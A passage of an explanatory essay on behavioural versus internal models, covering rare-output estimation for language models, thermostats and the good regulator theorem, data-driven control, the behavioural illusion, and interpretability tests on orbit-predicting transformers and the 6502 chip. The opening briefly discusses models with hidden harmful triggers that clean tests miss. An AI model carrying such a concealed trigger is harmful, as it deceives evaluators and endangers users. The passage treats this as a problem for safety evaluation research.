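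### How likely the worst case is

Both preprints show what could go wrong with some model, but Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may have no hidden triggers. The expected error is much smaller if harmful models are rare. If the tester in the earlier example has reason to think that only one model in a hundred is of the harmful kind, answering "no harm" after a clean record would be wrong by only about 0.0009 on average.

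The figure of one in a hundred can't come from the 10,000 clean tests, though. It is a prior belief of the kind Littlewood and Strigini discuss, which the tester might base on experience with similar models or on knowledge of how training works. Experience builds such confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, somebody who began with no opinion should put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, and it applies only if the next project is like the others. A new AI model may differ from its predecessors in a way that matters.

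### Aiming the tests

Testers who suspect a particular weakness can test more often in the conditions likely to expose it, then correct for how rare those conditions are, a method statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose one drive in a thousand takes place in snow, and a car loses control on 2% of snowy drives and never otherwise. Testers would need about 150,000 random drives for a 95% chance of seeing a loss of control, but only about 150 drives in snow. They could then multiply the failure rate in snow by the share of drives that are snowy to get the overall rate, one in 50,000.

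Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested automated methods for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. One group of methods searched for inputs that led to the output, then corrected the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Another fitted a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and extrapolated to the rare one. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search methods gave the best.

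Parulekar and Liu (2026) obtained less encouraging results in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The search often found no suitable input and so estimated the probability as zero, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. They also point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, and nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

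Extrapolation tended to err in the other direction, and its main method usually overestimated the probability of rare outputs. That method splits each recorded set of activations into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so a thousand recordings yield a million artificial ones. This treats the two pieces as independent, as the aircraft engineers treated their three programs.

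Parulekar and Liu's method estimates a rare probability in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The method generates artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes new ones near them, and repeats. Its accuracy depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the older extrapolation method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

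### Calculating rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to avoid generalising from samples of a model's behaviour at all. ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea by estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers at random, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a total of +40. Generalising from this sample gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator is based on the assumption that the scores of different numbers are unrelated and balance out, so the unchecked numbers are expected to add nothing to the total. The estimate is then 40/2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero and much closer to the truth. But nobody has proved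 that the scores are unrelated in this way, and if a similar assumption about a neural network were false, the estimate could be badly wrong.

For a single unit in a network, calculation can replace sampling. If the unit outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, and the input follows a standard bell curve, formulas give an average output of 0.399 and a probability of about one in a billion that the output exceeds 6. Sampling would take about a billion trials, on average, to produce one output that large.

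*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to simple networks with several layers. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and never runs an input through the network. Layer by layer, it uses the weights to approximate the units' averages, how the units vary together and, in more precise versions, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

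This is an exception to the limits on sampling, and it comes from using a model of the system. But the networks had random weights, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. Trained networks have structure that the method's assumptions may miss, and the inputs people type into a chatbot follow no simple formula. Inspecting a system's internals also has worst-case limits. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal nothing beyond its input-output behaviour.

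ARC plans to watch for structure as training creates it, use what it finds to correct the estimates, and eventually train models to have a low estimated probability of causing a catastrophe. According to the overview, written by one of its researchers, ARC has yet to fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure this way, and has spent very little time on realistic inputs.

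## Feedback controllers that work without a model

The case for interaction is strongest when the job is to steer a system, because very simple devices can keep complicated systems on course without forecasting.

In 2009 Richard Kennaway, who also took part in the discussion of sbenthall's post, made this case with a room thermostat. It turns the heating on when the temperature at its sensor falls to 20°C and off when it reaches 21°C. It doesn't measure the sunshine or the weather outside, and nothing in it represents the size of the room or the power of the heater. The room still stays at about the right temperature. A car's cruise control can work by a similar rule:

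output = constant × (reference − perception).

In a car's cruise control, the reference is the speed the driver has chosen, the perception is the measured speed, and the output sets the throttle. On a hill the car slows down, the difference between the two speeds grows and the throttle opens, although no part of the device measures the slope. Kennaway accepted that engineers can build controllers that contain models and make predictions, but he denied that control requires them. He said almost everyone gets this wrong when they first encounter the subject.

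Steam engines had a feedback controller long before cars did. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) analyses the Watt governor, a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If a mill owner connects another loom, the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that thinking, too, might work without internal representations.

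Weinberger points out that the governor doesn't hold the speed constant, although many descriptions say it does. It can let in more steam only while the engine runs a little slower, so a heavier load always leaves a slightly lower speed. Engineers later removed this speed error with controllers that also respond to the sum of past errors.

### Whether the thermostat has a model after all

Several readers replied to Kennaway that the thermostat's designer had a model, because the designer had to know that the heater warms the room and is powerful enough. Kennaway agreed, but said that this model was in the designer and not in the device. Once the thermostat is installed, its parts make it work regardless of what the designer was thinking, and designers are sometimes wrong about why their inventions work. He also gave the example of the knee-jerk reflex, which had no designer. One reader answered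 that evolution had still gathered evidence about which reflexes work.

Whether this reply helps the case for system models depends on what the designer needed to know. A designer can build a thermostat with a very crude behavioural model, knowing only that the sensor's reading rises when the heater is on. Anyone can learn this by switching on the heater and watching.

Another reader proposed that a controller has a model of its surroundings whenever knowing the controller's state lets one describe the surroundings more briefly. By this definition the thermostat has a model, since its reading carries information about the room. Kennaway thought the definition was too broad. In ordinary use, he said, a model contains quantities that are related to each other in the same way as the corresponding quantities in the real thing, which is why people can predict with it. He was willing to call the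 sensor's reading a trivial model of one temperature, but a thermometer has the same reading and controls nothing. The thermostat works because of the rule that links the reading to the heater, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

A third, more mathematical reply was that for some control problems, a rule like the one for cruise control is the best possible. A computer that worked out the probability of every state of the car and the road would then send the throttle the same commands, so perhaps the constant in the rule contains an implicit model. But the reader who argued this also noted that one rule can be the best for several different problems, so nobody can recover the implicit model from the rule without knowing a good deal about the system, its disturbances and how much errors matter.

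### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar idea to mobile robots in the 1980s. Many earlier robots used sensor readings to build an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors almost directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from nearby obstacles while another made it wander.

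His laboratory's robot Herbert collected drink cans from offices. One behaviour drove it up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert carried on as if it had found the can itself.

Brooks wrote in 1990 that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. This advice works best when the robot can sense everything that matters. Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, built a map of landmarks to find its way back to places it could no longer sense.

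### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to contradict both Kennaway and Brooks. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must build a model of it.

Their theorem concerns a system that produces events S, a regulator that produces actions R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

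H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and grows as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose the weather is cold half the time and mild half the time, and a heater has a high and a low setting. The room reaches 20°C if the heater is on high in cold weather or low in mild weather. It reaches 10°C if the heater is on low in cold weather, and 30°C if it is on high in mild weather. A regulator that always matches the setting to the weather keeps the room at 20°C, so the room's temperature has an entropy of zero.

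The proof starts from the assumption that a regulator keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, but sometimes uses settings with different results in the same weather. Changing it to produce the more common of those results more often, and the other less often, would make the outcomes less evenly spread. That would lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption. So all the settings the regulator uses in the same weather must have the same result, and the designer can keep one and drop the others. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one action for each event in the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are a mapping of the system's events.

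Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that what the theorem counts as a model isn't what people usually mean by one. A regulator that copies its input to its output would qualify, however complicated the system. So would one that never changes its setting, if no other setting gave a steadier result. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Since entropy measures only how varied the outcomes are, a regulator that kept the room at a steady 45°C would get a perfect score.

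The theorem doesn't refute Kennaway, because he claimed only that a device without a model can control a room's temperature well enough. His thermostat acts after the temperature has changed, and Conant and Ashby accept that such regulation can only partly succeed. They focused mainly on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance. In their example, a cow's nervous system detects cold air at the skin and generates heat before the blood has cooled. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) illustrates the theorem with a thermostat that, unlike Kennaway's, measures changes in the temperature outside.

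Wentworth also describes conditions under which the best regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives some information early and has to store what it needs until it acts, keeping as little as possible. Later information determines which of many tasks it faces. These tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states, given the early information, would change the best action in at least one task. The regulator must then store the equivalent of the full set of those probabilities. A robot that observes a building once, and only later receives instructions about which room to go to, is in roughly this position. A thermostat isn't, because it can read the temperature again whenever it needs to.

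In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment. The observer assigns each of the agent's internal states a set of environmental states that the agent treats as possible, and these sets change consistently as inputs arrive.

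The beliefs may be trivial, however, and they depend partly on the observer, since another observer could assign different ones. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why artificial-life researchers have built many agents that work without an apparent model. The theorem gives Kennaway's critics a precise sense in which his thermostat has a model, but an engineer who opened the thermostat wouldn't find a description of the room.

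### Using a record in place of equations

A controller can also combine feedback with predictions from a record of the system's past behaviour. This relies mainly on Jan Willems's fundamental lemma, which, like Kalman's result, concerns linear systems.

Suppose that every hour a room loses half its warmth relative to the outdoors, and each unit of heating adds one degree. An engineer who doesn't know this records five hours:

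| Hour | Heater setting | Degrees warmer than outdoors at the start of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.125 |

The engineer wants to predict the temperature after an hour if the room starts 4 degrees warmer than outdoors and the heater runs at 3. Neither number appears in the record. But the engineer can cut the record into two-hour windows and add three times the window that starts at hour 0 to four times the window that starts at hour 1. The combined heater settings are 3 and then 0, and the combined temperatures are 4 and then 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. This predicts that the room will be 5 degrees warmer than outdoors, without the engineer working out how fast it cools.

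For this to work in general, the lemma requires the system to be controllable in Kalman's sense and the recorded input to be varied enough, as *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) explains. If the state consists of n numbers and the engineer wants trajectories of length L, combinations of windows of L + n recorded inputs must be able to produce every possible input series of that length. Windows of length L from the full record can then be combined to give every trajectory of length L that the system can produce. If the heater had stayed at 1 throughout, no combination could represent an hour at 3 followed by an hour at 0.

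Van Waarde and colleagues extend the lemma to several short records, which helps with unstable systems and records that have gaps. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) notes that the results are exact only without noise. If the engineer had misread the temperature at hour 1 as 1.1, the same two windows would have given about 5.1 degrees. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes extensions to wider classes of system and to data that meet weaker requirements.

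*Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2018) uses the lemma to build a controller. A computer searches for a combination of recorded windows that begins like the latest readings and then comes as close to the target as possible. It applies the first inputs from that combination, takes new readings and searches again. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a linear system, this produces the same inputs and outputs as model predictive control, a standard method that plans with equations for the system.

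Engineers rarely have exact equations, so the usual alternative to data-driven control is to fit a model to the record and plan with that. *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2019) compares the two methods for devices that connect equipment to the electricity grid. The data-driven controller can always choose the plan made with the fitted model, so its own plan never scores worse on a combined measure of tracking error, control effort and the complexity of the combination of windows. These scores apply only to the plans, however. With noisy data, errors in the record can give a plan a good score, and the real system may not follow it.

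*Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2021) argues that working directly from data, rather than fitting a model first, may be more flexible and make it easier to allow for uncertainty. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) said that nobody had yet analyzed how the two approaches compare in performance. It also cited an argument that, without noise, the data-driven controller implicitly estimates the same predictive model as an older method that fits one. *Regularization in Data-driven Predictive Control* (2025) similarly interprets many data-driven methods as simplified versions of fitting a model and then planning with it.

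The comparison is therefore between two behavioural models, since neither method requires anyone to look inside the system. Both can predict responses to untried inputs if the system is linear and the engineer can put an upper limit on the size of its state. If someone opens a window and the room cools faster, the old record and the fitted model will both be wrong until the engineer collects new data.

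### How feedback misleads a prober

A controller may need no model of its surroundings, but somebody who wants to understand the controller by probing it faces a particular difficulty. Suppose the controller's output is

o = k(r − p),

where r is the reference, p the perception and k the controller's gain, or how strongly it reacts to an error. The perception depends on the output and on a disturbance d:

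p = go + d,

where g is the effect of one unit of output on the perception. Substituting the second equation into the first gives o = k(r − d)/(1 + kg). If a prober raises d by one unit and waits for the system to settle, the output therefore changes by −k/(1 + kg).

| Controller's gain, k | Effect of output, g | Change in output per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.999 |
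| 100 | 2 | −0.498 |

Making the controller ten times as sensitive changes the response by less than 1%, while doubling g halves it. When kg is large, the response is close to −1/g, which doesn't depend on the controller. The prober has learned how much output it takes to cancel the disturbance, which is a property of the surroundings.

The Watt governor has the same property. Weinberger explains that once the engine's speed settles, the turning force from the steam must equal the opposing force from the load. Someone who connected more looms and measured the steam would find that the two forces always matched, but would learn nothing about the weight of the governor's balls.

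Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, applied this reasoning to psychology. An experimenter who presents a stimulus is usually disturbing something that the person or animal already controls, so the response may just be whatever cancels the disturbance. In 1978 he had named the mistake of overlooking this the behavioural illusion. Powers also argued that nobody can directly set an organism's references from outside, whereas an engineer can change a thermostat's reference by turning a dial.

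The equations also show how a prober can avoid it. With k = 100 and g = 1, one unit of disturbance changes the perception by only 0.0099, but dividing the change in output by the change in perception gives −100, which reveals the gain. This requires very accurate measurements, since an error of 0.01 in the perception would be larger than the change itself. If the gain is low, the response to a disturbance depends much more on the controller. With g = 1, one unit of disturbance changes the output by −0.5 when k is 1 and by −0.667 when k is 2. The controller's response time also gives information about the controller.

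Another solution is for the prober to break the loop by fixing the perception p from outside. The output is then k(r − p), which no longer depends on g, so the experiment would reveal the controller's rule. But Weinberger notes that fixing the speed of a steam engine in this way would stop the governor from matching steam to load.

Probing can still identify what a device controls, because the device holds that quantity steady when someone tries to change it. Kennaway gives the example of a candle that keeps a thermostat's sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The sensor stays between 20°C and 21°C, while the room falls to between 15°C and 16°C. So the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match.

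Feedback can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the surroundings. If the reference is fixed and only disturbances vary, the controller's rule gives p = r − o/k. With k = 100 and g = 1, the recorded perception falls by 0.01 for each extra unit of output, even though a unit of output raises it by 1. Someone studying a heater's record could therefore conclude that heating slightly cools a room, because the heater runs hardest on cold days. Engineers who collect data while a controller is running have to allow for this bias. *Closed-loop Data-Enabled Predictive Control and its equivalence with Closed-loop Subspace Predictive Control* (2024) develops a version of the data-driven controller that does so.

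### Experiments on the behavioural illusion

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) asked a person to move a handle to keep a cursor on a screen level with a moving target. They fitted three models to one minute of practised tracking, during which the target moved up and down at a steady speed. The stimulus-response model calculated the handle's position directly from the target's. The planning model repeated the movement it had learned. The control model moved the handle at a speed proportional to the gap between the cursor and the target, with two numbers fitted to the person's behaviour.

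The researchers then ran the models under two new conditions, and only afterwards tested the person under them. In the first, the target's speed varied at random. In the second, a hidden disturbance also pushed the cursor up and down. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the person's.

| Condition | Stimulus-response | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady target (used for fitting) | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
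| Target speed varies | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| Speed varies and cursor disturbed | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

In the last condition, the person's handle movements had a correlation of −0.992 with the disturbance, although the person could see only the cursor and the target. The cursor's correlation with the disturbance was just 0.101. An observer who compared the disturbance with the handle movements might have concluded that the person was responding directly to the disturbance, which the person could not see.

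The stimulus-response model clearly shows that a behavioural model can pass one new test and fail the next. But the experiment had only one participant, and Bourbon and Powers, who favoured control theory, built the rival models themselves. They acknowledged that a stimulus-response model could fit if its stimulus were the accumulated gap between cursor and target, but objected that this gap depends partly on the person's own actions and so isn't an independent cause. This is a good objection to a theory in which stimuli alone determine behaviour, but someone who only wants forecasts might be satisfied with the revised model. Bourbon and Powers also based the control model on behaviour and an assumption about feedback, without examining the mechanism inside the participant.

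In *The behavioral illusion*, Jordon (1988) studied whether observers make the mistake that Powers described. An operator used a mouse to keep a letter x in position on a screen while a computer tried to move it. A letter o showed the mouse's movements. After three minutes, Jordon asked observers which letter best represented the operator's behaviour. Of the 80 who had watched without interruption, 87.5% chose o, although the computer's hidden disturbance was driving its movements. Of another 80, who saw the operator let go of the mouse for the second minute, 80% chose o.

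In a second experiment, with 40 people in each group, the observers could use a joystick to interfere with one of the letters. The figures fell to 70% without an interruption and 52.5% with one. Interaction therefore seems to have helped people recognise what the operator was controlling, though many still chose o.

One objection to Jordon's question is that someone could choose o and still understand that the operator was trying to keep x in place. The letter o did show what the operator's hand was doing, and many people would call that behaviour. The percentages would be better evidence of an illusion if Jordon had asked people what the operator was trying to do, or what would happen if the disturbance stopped.

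### When feedback is enough

Feedback depends on timely sensing. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and once a minute a controller changes the water temperature by the full error it measures. With an up-to-date reading, the water is right after one minute. If each reading is a minute old, the water is also right after one minute, but the controller then acts on the earlier reading and makes the water 10 degrees too hot. The temperature keeps swinging between 10 degrees too hot and 10 too cold forever. Correcting only half the measured error each time makes the swings die away. The designer can choose how much of the error to correct by knowing about the delay, or by trying several settings and watching the water temperature.

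The correction also has to push in the right direction. An introduction to a reprint of Bourbon and Powers describes an experiment in which Powers and Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between the handle and the cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and the control model made the error grow faster and faster. The person then regained control, but the model did not. The researchers fixed the model by adding a second level of control, which reversed the direction of the first level's corrections when it detected a runaway error.

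The controller also needs enough power to correct the error. Kennaway's thermostat can't cool a room when the air outside is hotter than the set temperature, and a cruise control can't hold a car's speed on a steep enough descent. Both devices keep applying the same rule after it stops working. Someone who has watched them only in mild weather or on gentle slopes may not know where these limits are.

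Finally, the errors must be recoverable. A room that drops to 19°C can warm up again, so a thermostat needs no warning of cold weather. A burst pipe cannot recover, so a controller that reacts only to leaks will act too late. A controller that keeps the pressure below a safe limit can prevent the burst, but somebody first has to know that pressure bursts pipes and roughly how much this pipe can take. They could learn that from the pipe's thickness and material, or by bursting similar pipes.

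## Experiments on systems whose workings are already known

When researchers propose a model of how a brain or a chatbot works, nobody has the correct model to compare it with. Some researchers have therefore tested their methods on systems that people already understand completely, such as simulated planets, a board game and an old computer chip. If a method can't find the known answer there, researchers have little reason to trust it on a brain. Success is weaker evidence about a method than failure, because researchers who know the answer can adjust the method until it produces that answer.

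### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn the laws that explain them.

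Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next bin in each record. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the real values perfectly. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that always repeats the planet's last position.

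Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

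The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of 1,000 predictions, the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Four more samples gave four more formulas. None of the five was Newton's, and three left out the distance.

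The network's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the changing formulas may only mean that no short formula fits the predictions well.

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of this method's predictions, so the examples were sufficient for a method that had the right variables.

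The control had an advantage, though, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and nobody could work out the mass from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, since a heavier planet feels more force but also needs more force to change its motion. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses within a system don't change, so if the force is F₁ at distance r₁, it is F₁ × (r₁/r)² at any other distance r. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

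Three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a similar test without fine-tuning. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although with Newton's law one known value is enough to calculate all the others. The models' training texts contained plenty of physics, so the law probably appeared in them many times and the models failed to apply it to numbers that weren't identified as forces. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

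### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when many rules fit the few examples it has seen. If a network sorts its inputs by the true state of the system, its guesses on a new task should depend only on that state.

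The simplest case is a counter on a row of five squares. It starts on square 1, and at each turn it moves left, moves right or stays, without leaving the row. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both put it on square 2. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next move in long lists of random legal moves. The probe then has five steps:

1. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random.
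2. Take 100 lists of moves, and label each list with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for a fixed set of other lists.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Two measures summarise the results. R-IB, for "respecting state", is the chance that two lists ending on the same square get the same predicted label. D-IB, for "distinguishing state", is the chance that two lists ending on different squares get different labels. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than an uninformative guess. A network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a low D-IB.

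They also tested networks trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. The state is the arrangement of the whole board. For the probe they used 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't score well just by noting which moves the players had made. The table covers five types of network.

| Network | Five squares: R-IB | Five squares: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
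|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five networks had learned their original task well. The move they rated most likely was always legal on the row of squares. In Othello it was legal more than 99% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, though the main text gives about 90%. Scores on the probe were higher when the row had fewer squares. For orbits, whose state is a set of continuous numbers, the researchers used a version of the probe that compares the network with a method given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

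The networks seem to have sorted positions partly by which moves were legal next. Different positions can allow the same moves, as the three middle squares do in the row of five. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs, and every other network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This is understandable, since the original training rewarded only predicting moves.

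The Othello scores are hard to interpret because training on the game made a transformer more accurate on a new task without raising its scores. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more tiles. On that task, a transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one. But the Othello training left its R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62.

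The paper reports that networks with better scores on the probe did better on the new tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but it omits the signs of those correlations. It calculates a combined score as R-IB/(1 − D-IB). Applying this formula to the published figures for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives correlations of about the reported size but in the opposite direction, so networks with higher scores did worse. One untrained network, with a D-IB of 0.99, strongly affects this result. The low Othello scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks couldn't use what they had learned about the board.

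The inductive bias probe is a behavioural test. Investigators need permission to train copies of the network, but they use only the copies' predictions, not their activations. Unlike an ordinary behavioural test, the probe measures how a network learns new tasks. Investigators have to propose a set of states beforehand, and they can't tell from a low score what the network uses instead. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so it may damage the knowledge they want to detect. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

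### Getting a transformer to compute forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so bin 3,500 is initially no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's position from its list of numbers in the network that Vafa's team had released. The best linear match had an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, they got four blurred clouds. It is hard to calculate the distance to the sun from such a map, let alone the force.

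They studied the problem further with small networks trained on simple waves. If V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes predictions coarser. Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

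Vafa's team had also tried ordinary numbers, which worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain why. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu's team solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

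The improved network still worked more like Kepler than like Newton. When it could see 100 earlier positions, probes of its activations recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. It had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the two latest positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

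Two positions matter because Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from where it is. To predict the next position, one also needs the current velocity, which two successive positions reveal. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. In these simulations, this term moves the planet 0.04 units towards the sun when the planet is 1 unit away, and 0.01 units when it is 2 units away. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long record, so it needs something equivalent to this term, which is proportional to the force. The rule for Powers's number A has the same form, since 1.96 times the current value is twice the current value minus 0.04 times it.

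Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a simple, general assumption that the future depends on the recent past, but they chose two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Two positions also suit their simulations particularly well because the sun's pull has the same strength in all of them. In Vafa's simulations, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, so a network would have needed at least a third position to infer how strong the pull was.

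Liu and colleagues also did not show that their network would pass the earlier test. They used activation probes instead of fine-tuning, so they don't know whether the network uses the information they found. However, as they lengthened the context from two positions to 100, the match with force steadily weakened and the match with the ellipse steadily improved, as one would expect if the networks were using these quantities.

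The Newtonian network also made less accurate long-range predictions than networks that saw more positions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better on motion unlike anything in its training data, but they tested only elliptical orbits. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu adds that almost anyone can predict the flight of a ball, probably by extending a familiar curve rather than by solving Newton's equations.

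So training a network to fit behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will learn a system model, but it sometimes produces one.

### A chip with every transistor visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a computer chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). A simulator based on this map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

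Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers only let each game start up and run for ten simulated seconds.

Neuroscientists often try to learn what a part of the brain does from the abilities an animal or patient loses when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor, one at a time, to stay switched on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

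| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

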